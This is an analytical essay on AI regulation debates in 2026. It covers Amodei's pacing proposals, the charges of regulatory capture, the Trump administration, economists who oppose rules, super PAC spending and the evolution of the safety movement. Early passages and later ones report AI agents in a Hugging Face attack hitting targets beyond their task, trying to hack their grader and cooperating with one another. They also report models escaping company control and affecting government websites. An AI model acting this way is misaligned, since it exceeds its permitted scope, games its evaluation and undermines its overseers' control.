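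Amodei's view of speed changed in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He was struck by how the agents worked together. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, tried to hack the system that graded them, and sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

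He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them to make later models safe would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

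This is a good reason to value time more now than in 2023, but it answers only part of the case for the earlier pause. The 2023 letter's signatories also wanted time to create regulators and agree on shared rules, and governments could have done that work while the models were still primitive. Amodei now says society needs time for public deliberation, and in June he complained that political institutions were slow. Their slowness is a reason to have started the work earlier.

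The essay came out days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over worries about the technology's safety. A New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) mentions the two events together, but the resignation cannot have started Amodei thinking about pacing, because he had signed the employees' letter in July, about six weeks earlier. The resignation may have affected when he published the essay or how urgent he sounded.

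Amodei also accepts a limit on how much America can slow down. In his September essay he writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious security risk. The Institute for Progress put that lead at about eight months, which is less than the extra year or two he hopes to gain. He therefore needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China, and he proposes to seek both, using tighter controls on chip exports to lengthen the lead.

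### What Amodei wants in a law

In September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators and asked companies and governments to coordinate on the rest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to what Congress should do. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five proposals in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model (one of the most advanced) or began using one internally. They would also report serious incidents.
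2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use, under a procedure designed to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with roughly the access that an employee has.
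4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. One version is a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to improve future ones.
5. Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second proposal shows how much Amodei's position has changed. In 2024 Anthropic asked Scott Wiener to narrow the parts of SB 1047 that would have let California punish a company before any harm occurred. It later told Governor Newsom, without much enthusiasm, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei now wants a government to be able to stop a company before it finishes a model.

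The fourth proposal is the most original. VandeHei and Allen give the suggested waiting period as 60 to 90 days. The rule would have little effect while progress was gradual but would restrict companies severely if it became explosive. If one generation takes six months to build anyway, a 60-day wait changes little, especially as researchers can keep working with the older model in the meantime. If automated research cut the building time to a day, as Samuel Hammond fears, a company could in theory go through hundreds of generations in a year, each helping to build the next. A 60-day wait would limit it to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four.

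The waiting period limits how often the models can improve one another, but not how much they improve each time. It also covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to split one large advance into many that are each too small to count. Amodei's fifth proposal would deal with both problems if legislators found a way to measure the rate of progress.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could do so safely.

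Amodei also rejects two provisions that companies often want in return for accepting regulation: broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. A company that obeyed the law would still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Amodei does not think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz, who criticises him at length elsewhere, agrees.

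### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies were asking for rules that would serve their own interests. He argued that a big laboratory selling one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but firms that make small custom models for businesses cannot.

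If complying cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 per cent of the revenue of a company that brings in $50 billion, but it would bankrupt a start-up that brings in $10 million. Sacks is therefore right that a law covering every developer would help the largest companies. But Amodei's proposals are for frontier models, and legislators can exempt small companies, as California's did from the main duties in SB 53.

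However, VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers would leave that danger unaddressed, but including them would make Sacks's objection much stronger. His objection is also stronger when a company is trying to join the leaders, because that company would have to satisfy evaluators and wait for permission while the established companies were already earning money from approved models.

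Suspicion of the companies extends beyond Trump's allies. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, published in the conservative Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares Doescher's suspicion about who would write the rules and does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. But Noah still supports regulation, and calls Trump a fool for saying that none is needed.

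Sacks has a financial interest too, since investors in start-ups gain from having few rules. Nearly everyone in this dispute has such an interest, so it shouldn't disqualify their arguments.

### The charge that companies will never restrain themselves

Sacks thinks the companies want regulation because it would benefit them, but David Karpf, a political scientist who studies technology, argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026) that they will avoid any real restraint. He accepts that people inside the laboratories sincerely fear what they are building, though he thinks they have talked one another into extreme beliefs. But he expects the companies to abandon any promise that becomes inconvenient, because each wants to win and each leader has convinced himself that humanity's fate depends on his company getting there first.

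He wrote this two days before Amodei's September essay. A week later, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* made a similar point, that none of the leaders who had endorsed pacing had named a model it would delay.

Amodei now partly agrees with Karpf. He wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single defector could endanger everyone. This contradicts Karpf's claim that people in the AI safety community don't believe government should intervene. It better fits Karpf's other description, in which industry leaders agree on terms that governments then adopt and enforce.

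If companies will always break their promises, the natural remedy is a law. Karpf does not trust the Trump administration to write or enforce one, so he would rather slow the industry by fighting data centres and changing who holds power in it after a financial crash. This blunt remedy is close to the crude outcome the Institute for Progress wants to avoid.

Mowshowitz has a different objection to Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". The idea is that Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers makes other companies copy them. When a particular practice attracts new recruits, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. But he admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz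 thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate", so encouraging rivals to match them does little to make up for encouraging them to go faster.

### How to tell concern from self-interest

In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, everyone would know that they were seeking regulatory capture or trying to influence the election. Accepting a costly delay while rivals continue would be good evidence of a company's sincerity, but refusing proves little, because even a frightened company may face the prisoner's dilemma that Hammond wants an agreement to solve.

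By the end of November Anthropic had partly met the challenge. It had begun to wait 14 days after training each model before using it for research to improve future models. It had also postponed training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, and VandeHei and Allen report that it had pushed back its release schedule. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay in training. These steps slow Anthropic down, but less than the law he wants would. He proposes a wait four to six times as long, and a 14-day wait would still allow about 26 rounds of self-improvement a year. A delay that let a competitor overtake Anthropic would be much stronger evidence.

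The details of the rules a company supports also help show its motives. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would ask for protection from lawsuits and for a weak federal law that preempted, or overrode, stricter state ones. Amodei opposed both in November. However, Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Anthropic had proposed a bill in October that included preemption, and that one of its senior policy staff later retreated from parts of the bill. The company says it has opposed preemption only where there is no rigorous federal regulation, which would make the bill consistent with its policy. If it dropped an unpopular clause because of a backlash, that shows only that it listens to criticism.

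OpenAI's record is harder to defend. Curi quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, as saying that the company's proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to block states from regulating AI. OpenAI replied that it had engaged with both parties and with state legislatures across the country.

Amodei met Trump at the White House in late September but did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published its account the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete. Waiting to finish the reviews is a reasonable excuse, but an awkward one for a company that wants the law to require incident reports.

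The fear inside the companies looks real. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. On the day Amodei published his second essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. The finding gave outside experts something specific to examine, which matters because companies sometimes exaggerate their products' capabilities in order to attract investors.

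Amodei may sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster and also, without noticing, prefer the safeguards that his company finds easiest to provide. His motives matter fairly little for a law, because legislators can judge each clause by what it does and who pays for it. They matter far more for voluntary promises, which the Trump administration has mainly relied on so far, because a company can break a promise it made in bad faith.

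### Vance in Paris and the ban on state AI laws

Vice-President JD Vance set out the administration's early position at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, the government should consider whether the rules would help the public or the company. Sacks made the same argument against Amodei more than a year and a half later.

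That spring, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill, with no federal rules to replace them. Some Republicans soon rebelled, which Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* attributes to nervousness about a decade with no AI regulation at all. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said she had not known it contained the ban. She called the ban a violation of states' rights and warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a milder version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected.

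On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates how much opinion had changed, because even Cruz, the ban's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The rebels cared more about states' rights, children and the power of technology companies than about extinction. Greene came closest to worrying about the technology itself in her remark about the next ten years, but she was expressing uncertainty more than predicting catastrophe.

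Trump continued to pursue preemption after Congress refused to pass a ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. The order was weaker than the ban would have been, because a president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order.

### The White House in 2026

In 2026 Trump signed another executive order, on early government access to new AI models. Early access can help defend against hackers, because it gives officials time to repair the security weaknesses a model finds before the public can use it. Officials can want this access without believing that AI might escape human control, and access alone does not give them the power to hold a model back.

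Trump's statements in the autumn make it hard to defend calling him a "decel", as 404 Media did in July. Its article, *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, mocked the accelerationists for having supported him. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". At about the same time, Vance remarked that the companies were "begging the government to regulate them".

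On 29 September Trump brought the technology leaders to the White House, and six companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Amodei later credited the administration with recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But Basu sums up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Trump also backed building more data centres at the event (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). He signed a new executive order and renamed AI "Super Intelligence". Robles reports that Vance still preferred working with the companies to regulating them, which is roughly what he had said in Paris (*White House unveils 'super intelligence'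 executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

Trump's tone then softened. In early October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which began working on a process for companies to report incidents. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China. But on 19 November, in remarks to foreign leaders reported by Bloomberg, he said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management and that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new law or real enforcement.

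### How much of this was a change of belief?

Pressure from voters is the most likely explanation for the softer tone. Berkowitz wrote in September, 51 days before the midterm elections, that data centres were unpopular and that legislators were begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep it in session to act on AI. The Democrats then won both chambers. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI". Two weeks after the election, Trump rejected robust regulation in front of foreign leaders, which he would have had less reason to do if he had become convinced that AI was dangerous. He may have said this to please a different audience, but that would also suggest that his statements don't reliably reflect his beliefs.

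The risk of cyberattacks probably explains some of the policy. The July attacks demonstrated the danger, and Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The administration also agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in a footnote. A hotline wins few votes, so agreeing to one is better evidence of real concern than a campaign speech. Governments may want a hotline because they fear that AI might act without orders, or because each side might mistake an accident for an attack.

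Rivalry among Republicans mattered most in 2025, when those who distrusted large technology companies defeated colleagues who wanted to free the companies from state laws. In 2026 some Republican senators were angrier with the people warning about AI than about the dangers they described. John Curtis of Utah complained to Curi that the industry was "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI's value to the public. In October Bernie Moreno of Ohio wrote to Amodei to criticise his "panic-inducing commentary". Several officials told Curi they wished AI executives would talk less about catastrophe and just build safe products.

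There is therefore little evidence that Trump or Vance has come to fear a catastrophe, and fairly good evidence that both still object to regulation. Their objections will matter more in the new Congress. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has promised comprehensive legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever the Democrats passed. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. Parthasarathy thinks some Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

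## Growth advocates who still oppose regulation, and the campaign against the safety movement

Voters and party rivalries strongly influenced the Trump administration's view of AI regulation, but several economists and commentators oppose new rules for reasons that have little to do with elections. Investors in AI have also spent heavily on candidates who share that opposition. In autumn 2026, supporters and opponents of regulation accused each other of running hidden campaigns.

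### Cowen on rivals, crashes and bottlenecks

Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, expects AI to do a great deal of good and thinks America cannot usefully slow it. In March 2026 he wrote a column for The Free Press called "How to Lose the AI Arms Race". According to its summary, the government may be tempted to slow AI, but "our enemies won't".

Cowen had not changed his mind by about the start of August, after the attack on Hugging Face. When a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered in The Free Press, "Not much". He thought the technology would survive even a financial crash, as Amazon, eBay and Google survived the end of the dot-com bubble. He was not very worried that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that invests in AI, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. He wrote that some AI companies might go bankrupt, but the foundation for building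 the models would remain and grow.

A crash is a poor guide to what a law could do. When a company goes bankrupt, somebody else can buy its data centres and carry on, but a rule about how companies use data centres would bind the new owner too. If hardly anything can slow AI, regulation can't reduce growth much either. Cowen can answer that American rules would slow only America, but then his case depends mostly on what China would do. The Institute for Progress and Forethought both think America could slow its research for a while and stay ahead. Neither estimate would justify slowing for many years without an agreement.

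Cowen also expects AI to change the economy less than either camp does. In a May talk summarised in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he said that human bottlenecks would limit AI to raising annual growth from about 2 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. Even so, he called AI "plan A" for stabilising public debt. After 30 years, the extra half a percentage point would make incomes about 16 per cent higher than they would otherwise be.

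If people and institutions slow AI's good uses, they will also slow some harmful ones, which is a reason to doubt the most sudden disasters. But smaller benefits also justify less risk. In Charles Jones's simpler model, if a year of life is worth six years of consumption, extra growth of 10 per cent a year justifies an annual extinction risk of up to about 1.7 per cent. Extra growth of half a percentage point justifies only about 0.08 per cent, or one in 1,200. Without longer lives, Cowen's growth forecast therefore supports caution more than speed. But he expects longer lives too, and in Jones's fuller model they greatly raise the acceptable risk.

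### Should doomers bet against the market?

Cowen thinks people's investments show what they really believe. He argues that if doomers expected a disaster, they would buy puts, contracts that pay out when share prices fall. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he was unimpressed by worriers who owned shares that would gain from AI, because shares can earn a normal return even if their owner's theory is wrong. He wrote that bets on falling prices "reveal your true soul". When some people told him that markets are bad at pricing distant risks, he answered that this was all the more reason to buy puts.

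Cowen had made a related argument two years earlier in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). At a conference on progress in Berkeley, many doomers had insisted to him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a very capable AI would hide its intentions. He replied that if share prices did not fall at all beforehand, neither events nor further thought would have persuaded investors, so the doomers were predicting that their own ideas would fail to convince them.

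Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, answered that people worried about AI mostly advise him to buy shares. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend large bets that the whole market will rise fast. They believe that AI will transform the world and might then kill everyone, but only the first belief has much bearing on share prices. For an investor, Yglesias wrote, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He found it "a little embarrassing" that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

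An investor who becomes more afraid that AI will cause extinction has a reason to save less, but not necessarily to change what she invests in. Suppose she sees a 60 per cent chance that AI will triple share prices within ten years, a 30 per cent chance that prices will stay flat and a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone without warning. She can spend her money only in the first two cases, and the boom is twice as likely as the flat market, so she should buy shares. If she then raises the chance of extinction to 55 per cent and lowers the boom to 30 and the flat market to 15, the boom is still twice as likely as the flat market, so she should still buy shares.

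This also answers Cowen's 2024 argument. An investor can accept everything the doomers say and still keep her shares, so steady share prices don't show that nobody is convinced. Dario Amodei, for example, signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk and still owns part of Anthropic.

The challenge is fairer to people who expect a disaster that most of humanity would survive. A smaller version of the pandemic that Noah Smith fears, or the botnet attack that Amodei fears, would probably crash the market and leave many people alive to collect the payout. But puts expire, so the buyer has to guess the date or keep buying new ones. If the chance of a crash is 1 per cent a year, and puts cost 1 per cent of her savings each year and pay out 40 per cent of her savings in a crash, she will lose an average of 60 cents of every dollar she spends on them. She might still want the puts as insurance,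 which is how Cowen sees them, but declining to buy them at that price doesn't prove that she is insincere.

Strange Loop Canon's author at first suspected that doomers were wrong to say they could not bet on their beliefs, but he concluded that someone who cannot tell what will happen or when has very little to bet on. Being right about AI does not prevent losses either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts of AI investment Dylan Matthews had praised, founded the fund that lost $35 billion.

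### Cochrane: wait for experience

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, doubts that regulators can foresee what a new technology will do. Daron Acemoglu had written that disrupting complex social relations can have all kinds of unforeseen consequences. In the conclusion of a 2024 essay, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane replies that people who cannot foresee the consequences cannot write good rules about them. According to Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*, he concludes that we should not regulate AI until we have experience of what it does and what it costs. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who recommended the essay, described himself as "somewhat more worried" than Cochrane.

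Cochrane also expects large companies to capture their regulators, and there is good evidence for this from social media. Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in June 2026, Nick Gillespie recalled that Mark Zuckerberg offered in 2018 to help Congress regulate his industry, and openly said that a larger company like Facebook could afford to comply more easily than a small one. a16z, the firm of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, makes the same argument with the story of the Baptists, who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol, and the bootleggers, who profited from the ban. It thinks bankers were the bootleggers of the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which left the biggest banks larger than before. But a company can profit from weak rules as easily as from strict ones, and both founders of a16z have paid to elect politicians who favour light regulation.

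Cochrane's examples concern different dangers. Some are past fears that machines would cause lasting mass unemployment. Those fears have so far been wrong, but that is evidence only about job losses. The case for waiting is also strongest for job losses, because a government can watch unemployment rise and respond with benefits or retraining.

His examples of inventions with unforeseen effects, from the printing press to the internet, partly apply to catastrophic risk. If nobody foresaw what printing would do to Europe, a regulator probably can't foresee how AI will go wrong, and may guard against the wrong disaster. But people had generations to learn from the harm printing did. Waiting for experience makes sense only if people can survive the first harm and learn from it, as they can with a chatbot's bad tax advice but may not with an engineered virus.

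Some regulation now passes Cochrane's own test. Since July 2026, governments have had experience of AI models breaking into other companies' systems, so a duty to secure test environments or report break-ins would not rest on speculation. Cochrane discussed the economists' statement "We Must Act Now" on a podcast of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where he is an adjunct scholar. In *That Economists' Statement About AI*, Bourne lists the dangers of government "steering" a technology among the podcast's subjects. The podcast came out about a week after the statement, just as OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it is probably too early to show what Cochrane thought of the attack.

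### Pethokoukis: faster may be safer

James Pethokoukis, who writes the newsletter *Faster, please!*, goes further than Cochrane and presents speed as a remedy for the danger. In *AI acceleration*, from early 2025, he relies on a paper by Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell of Stanford. They argue that concern for humanity's survival should usually lead people to speed up technological progress, because faster progress shortens the time spent in each dangerous phase. It also makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on safety. They expect the risk of extinction to rise at first and later fall, as pollution has done in some industrialised countries.

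The first reason depends on where the danger comes from. Pethokoukis imagines that developing AI safely takes ten steps, which society could complete in five years or 20. If each year carries a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent on the slow route and only 2.5 per cent on the fast one. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves, and each carries a 1 per cent risk, the total is about 9.6 per cent at either speed. If hurrying doubles the risk of each step, because nobody has time to test one model before building the next, the total risk on the fast route is about 18 per cent.

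AI seems to bring both kinds of danger. OpenAI lost control of its models in July while testing what new systems could do, which looks like the risk of taking a step. The risk that a murderer will use an existing model to design a virus continues every year until defences improve, and faster progress on vaccines and early detection would shorten that period. So Pethokoukis's argument is a good case for speeding up defensive work, but a much weaker one for speeding up everything at once.

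The second reason holds only if people become wealthier before the danger arrives and spend that wealth on safety. Jones's figures suggest that the United States should already spend far more on safety than it does. Pethokoukis acknowledges that Jones's earlier paper points toward more caution.

Pethokoukis prefers targeted regulation to a general slowdown. His column ends with Aschenbrenner's proposals, which include better security at AI laboratories, a partnership between government and industry with proper oversight, and a regime to stop the technology spreading to hostile states. Aschenbrenner had warned that an international race through an intelligence explosion would be extremely risky. Pethokoukis wrote the column more than a year before the attacks of July 2026, so it does not show whether they changed his mind.

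### Lind: existing law and the Covid comparison

The writer Michael Lind (2026) responded to the alarm of September 2026 in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, arguing that governments can deal with AI mainly through existing laws, with some changes. He writes that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, communications and war. On this view, a hospital's diagnostic software and an army's drones need different rules from different regulators.

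Lind is also sceptical of voluntary promises. He notes that most successful self-regulation has been in fields such as video games, where mistakes do the public little harm. He is encouraged that President Trump and Lina Khan, who enforced competition law aggressively under President Biden, both want to use existing law. But Khan's position is further from his than he suggests. She wrote that "We can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", which leaves room for new laws.

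The sector-by-sector approach also misses harm that occurs while a company is still testing a model. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any hospital or army had used them, so no medical or military regulator would have had a reason to examine the test. Prosecutors and courts can act after a break-in but mostly cannot require a company to prevent one.

Lind's comparison with Covid has some force. In 2020 frightened governments relied on uncertain forecasts, adopted sweeping measures within weeks and kept some of them long after the reasons had weakened. A government frightened of AI could do the same, and the line under Lind's headline reads "Rushed regulation is bad regulation". But the virus was real and killed millions of people, and governments had to rush partly because they had prepared so little. The pandemic is therefore at least as good an argument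 for working out the rules before an emergency. The Institute for Progress wants to do that because it fears crude laws as much as Lind does.

### The super PACs

Both sides spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the first large super PAC for AI, started in August 2025. It said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to NOTUS. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reports that its founders followed the cryptocurrency industry's example. In 2024 that industry spent heavily to defeat a few critics in Congress, which made other politicians reluctant to oppose it.

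Public First began some months later as a rival. Other groups campaigned against politicians they saw as allies of the AI industry. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) collects the donors and results below from federal filings and press reports, except for Amodei's gift, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports.

| Group | Main known donors | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
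| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost the three competitive races it chose; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to its nonprofit arm; Dario Amodei, $1 million | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
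| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI-industry money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they opposed lost |

According to Gage, filings up to 6 November show that the safety and populist groups, which wanted more regulation, spent $44.4 million on candidates, while Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million. The filings don't establish which side spent more overall, because they leave out much of what nonprofit groups spend, and Leading the Future raised far more than it reported spending on candidates. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

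Anthropic's gifts are also hard to trace to particular races. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. But a donor who pays for a group's other work frees the group's remaining money for campaigns, so the restriction probably limits election spending less than it seems to.

The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June, where Leading the Future tried to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, most of it in his favour. That was more than two-fifths of their spending on primaries that year. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

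In April, Leicht's *Failing the Future* had predicted that the strategy would go wrong even if Bores lost. Leicht wants a more moderate form of accelerationism to succeed. He argued that defeating a targeted candidate frightens other politicians only when everyone can see why the candidate lost, and that Bores had used the attacks to become better known and raise money. He also argued that accelerationists were opposing every serious proposal without offering one of their own, so their rivals would write the law when Congress finally acted.

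Leading the Future was cautious after that. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and ended with just over $20 million unspent. Backing candidates in safe seats can make a super PAC look powerful for little money. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for the main cryptocurrency super PAC, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White is a long-standing critic of the industry, but the difference is too large to be explained by how the results are presented.

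Two groups opposed allies of the industry, and all of those candidates lost. Gage counts 11 defeats, but both groups opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so the total is ten people, nine Republicans and one Democrat. Most of those Republicans might have lost anyway, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year.

Public First's results are more informative, because it supported candidates of both parties on the same issue. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than AI-related spending. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But they add that more voters named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living, and that AI's effect on the results is unclear. They write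 for the Center for AI Safety, which would gain from claiming a victory, so this admission is more credible than it would be from a neutral observer.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes show how unpopular data centres are, but they are little evidence that voters fear an AI catastrophe. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) concluded that AI had not decided the election, but that the Democrats' victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely.

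### Two accusations of a hidden campaign

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by the technology investor Peter Thiel, accused effective altruists of planning the public demand for a slowdown. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) argues that they exploited the attack on Hugging Face, the employees' letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Wang links Guidelight's leaders to effective altruism through their earlier jobs, donations and online accounts, and links Encode to it through its funders. He adds that two congressmen who introduced AI bills within two days of OpenAI's disclosure had received donations from Anthropic.

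The organisational help was real, and so are many of the ties. But a letter rarely gets more than a thousand signatures without an organiser, and Wang wrongly describes this one as a call for the government to slow AI down. The signatories asked for the means to slow it later. The donations are weaker evidence than they seem, because American companies cannot give directly to candidates for Congress, and such totals combine gifts from employees and company committees. Wang even counts a job at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to effective altruism, though the institute promotes technological progress and held the conference where Cowen argued with the doomers.

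Tyler Johnston had already made the opposite accusation. He runs the Midas Project, the group that accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53, so he is also a party to the dispute. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts from dozens of Twitter accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to Leading the Future, a16z, other industry groups or the White House.

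Johnston chose the accounts because they were spreading these attacks, so his sample cannot show how much of the backlash came from people with ties to the industry. He also found active critics with no known ties, including some on the left who think the talk of danger is hype. The timing is weak evidence of coordination, since a resignation thread with 173 million views would have provoked angry replies anyway. He concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting the message about AI risk.

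The funding of both sides is well documented, but a secret plan by either is not. Wang and Johnston both show that people who agree with one another often share employers and donors, but this would be true even if nobody were giving them instructions. Neither produces messages or contracts setting out what to say and when, which would be much better evidence.

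## How the doomer side changed, and why some of its members signed a statement with accelerationists

By October 2026 members of the safety movement disagreed about what to ask for, although the Stanford Review portrayed the movement as a disciplined campaign. Some wanted AI companies to stop at once, while others wanted only the means to slow down later. A few people who had worked alongside them had concluded that AI development should go faster. In November many of the movement's leaders joined the founder of e/acc in publicly attacking Anthropic, the AI company whose staff had most openly shared their fears.

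### From a six-month pause to an international ban

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to stop all large training runs worldwide, indefinitely. He argued that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe and that six months would not be long enough to find out.

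Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had spent most of its two decades on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI no longer expected anyone's research to succeed in time, and it had found the public and officials more receptive to drastic warnings than it had assumed. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued for an international ban in a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

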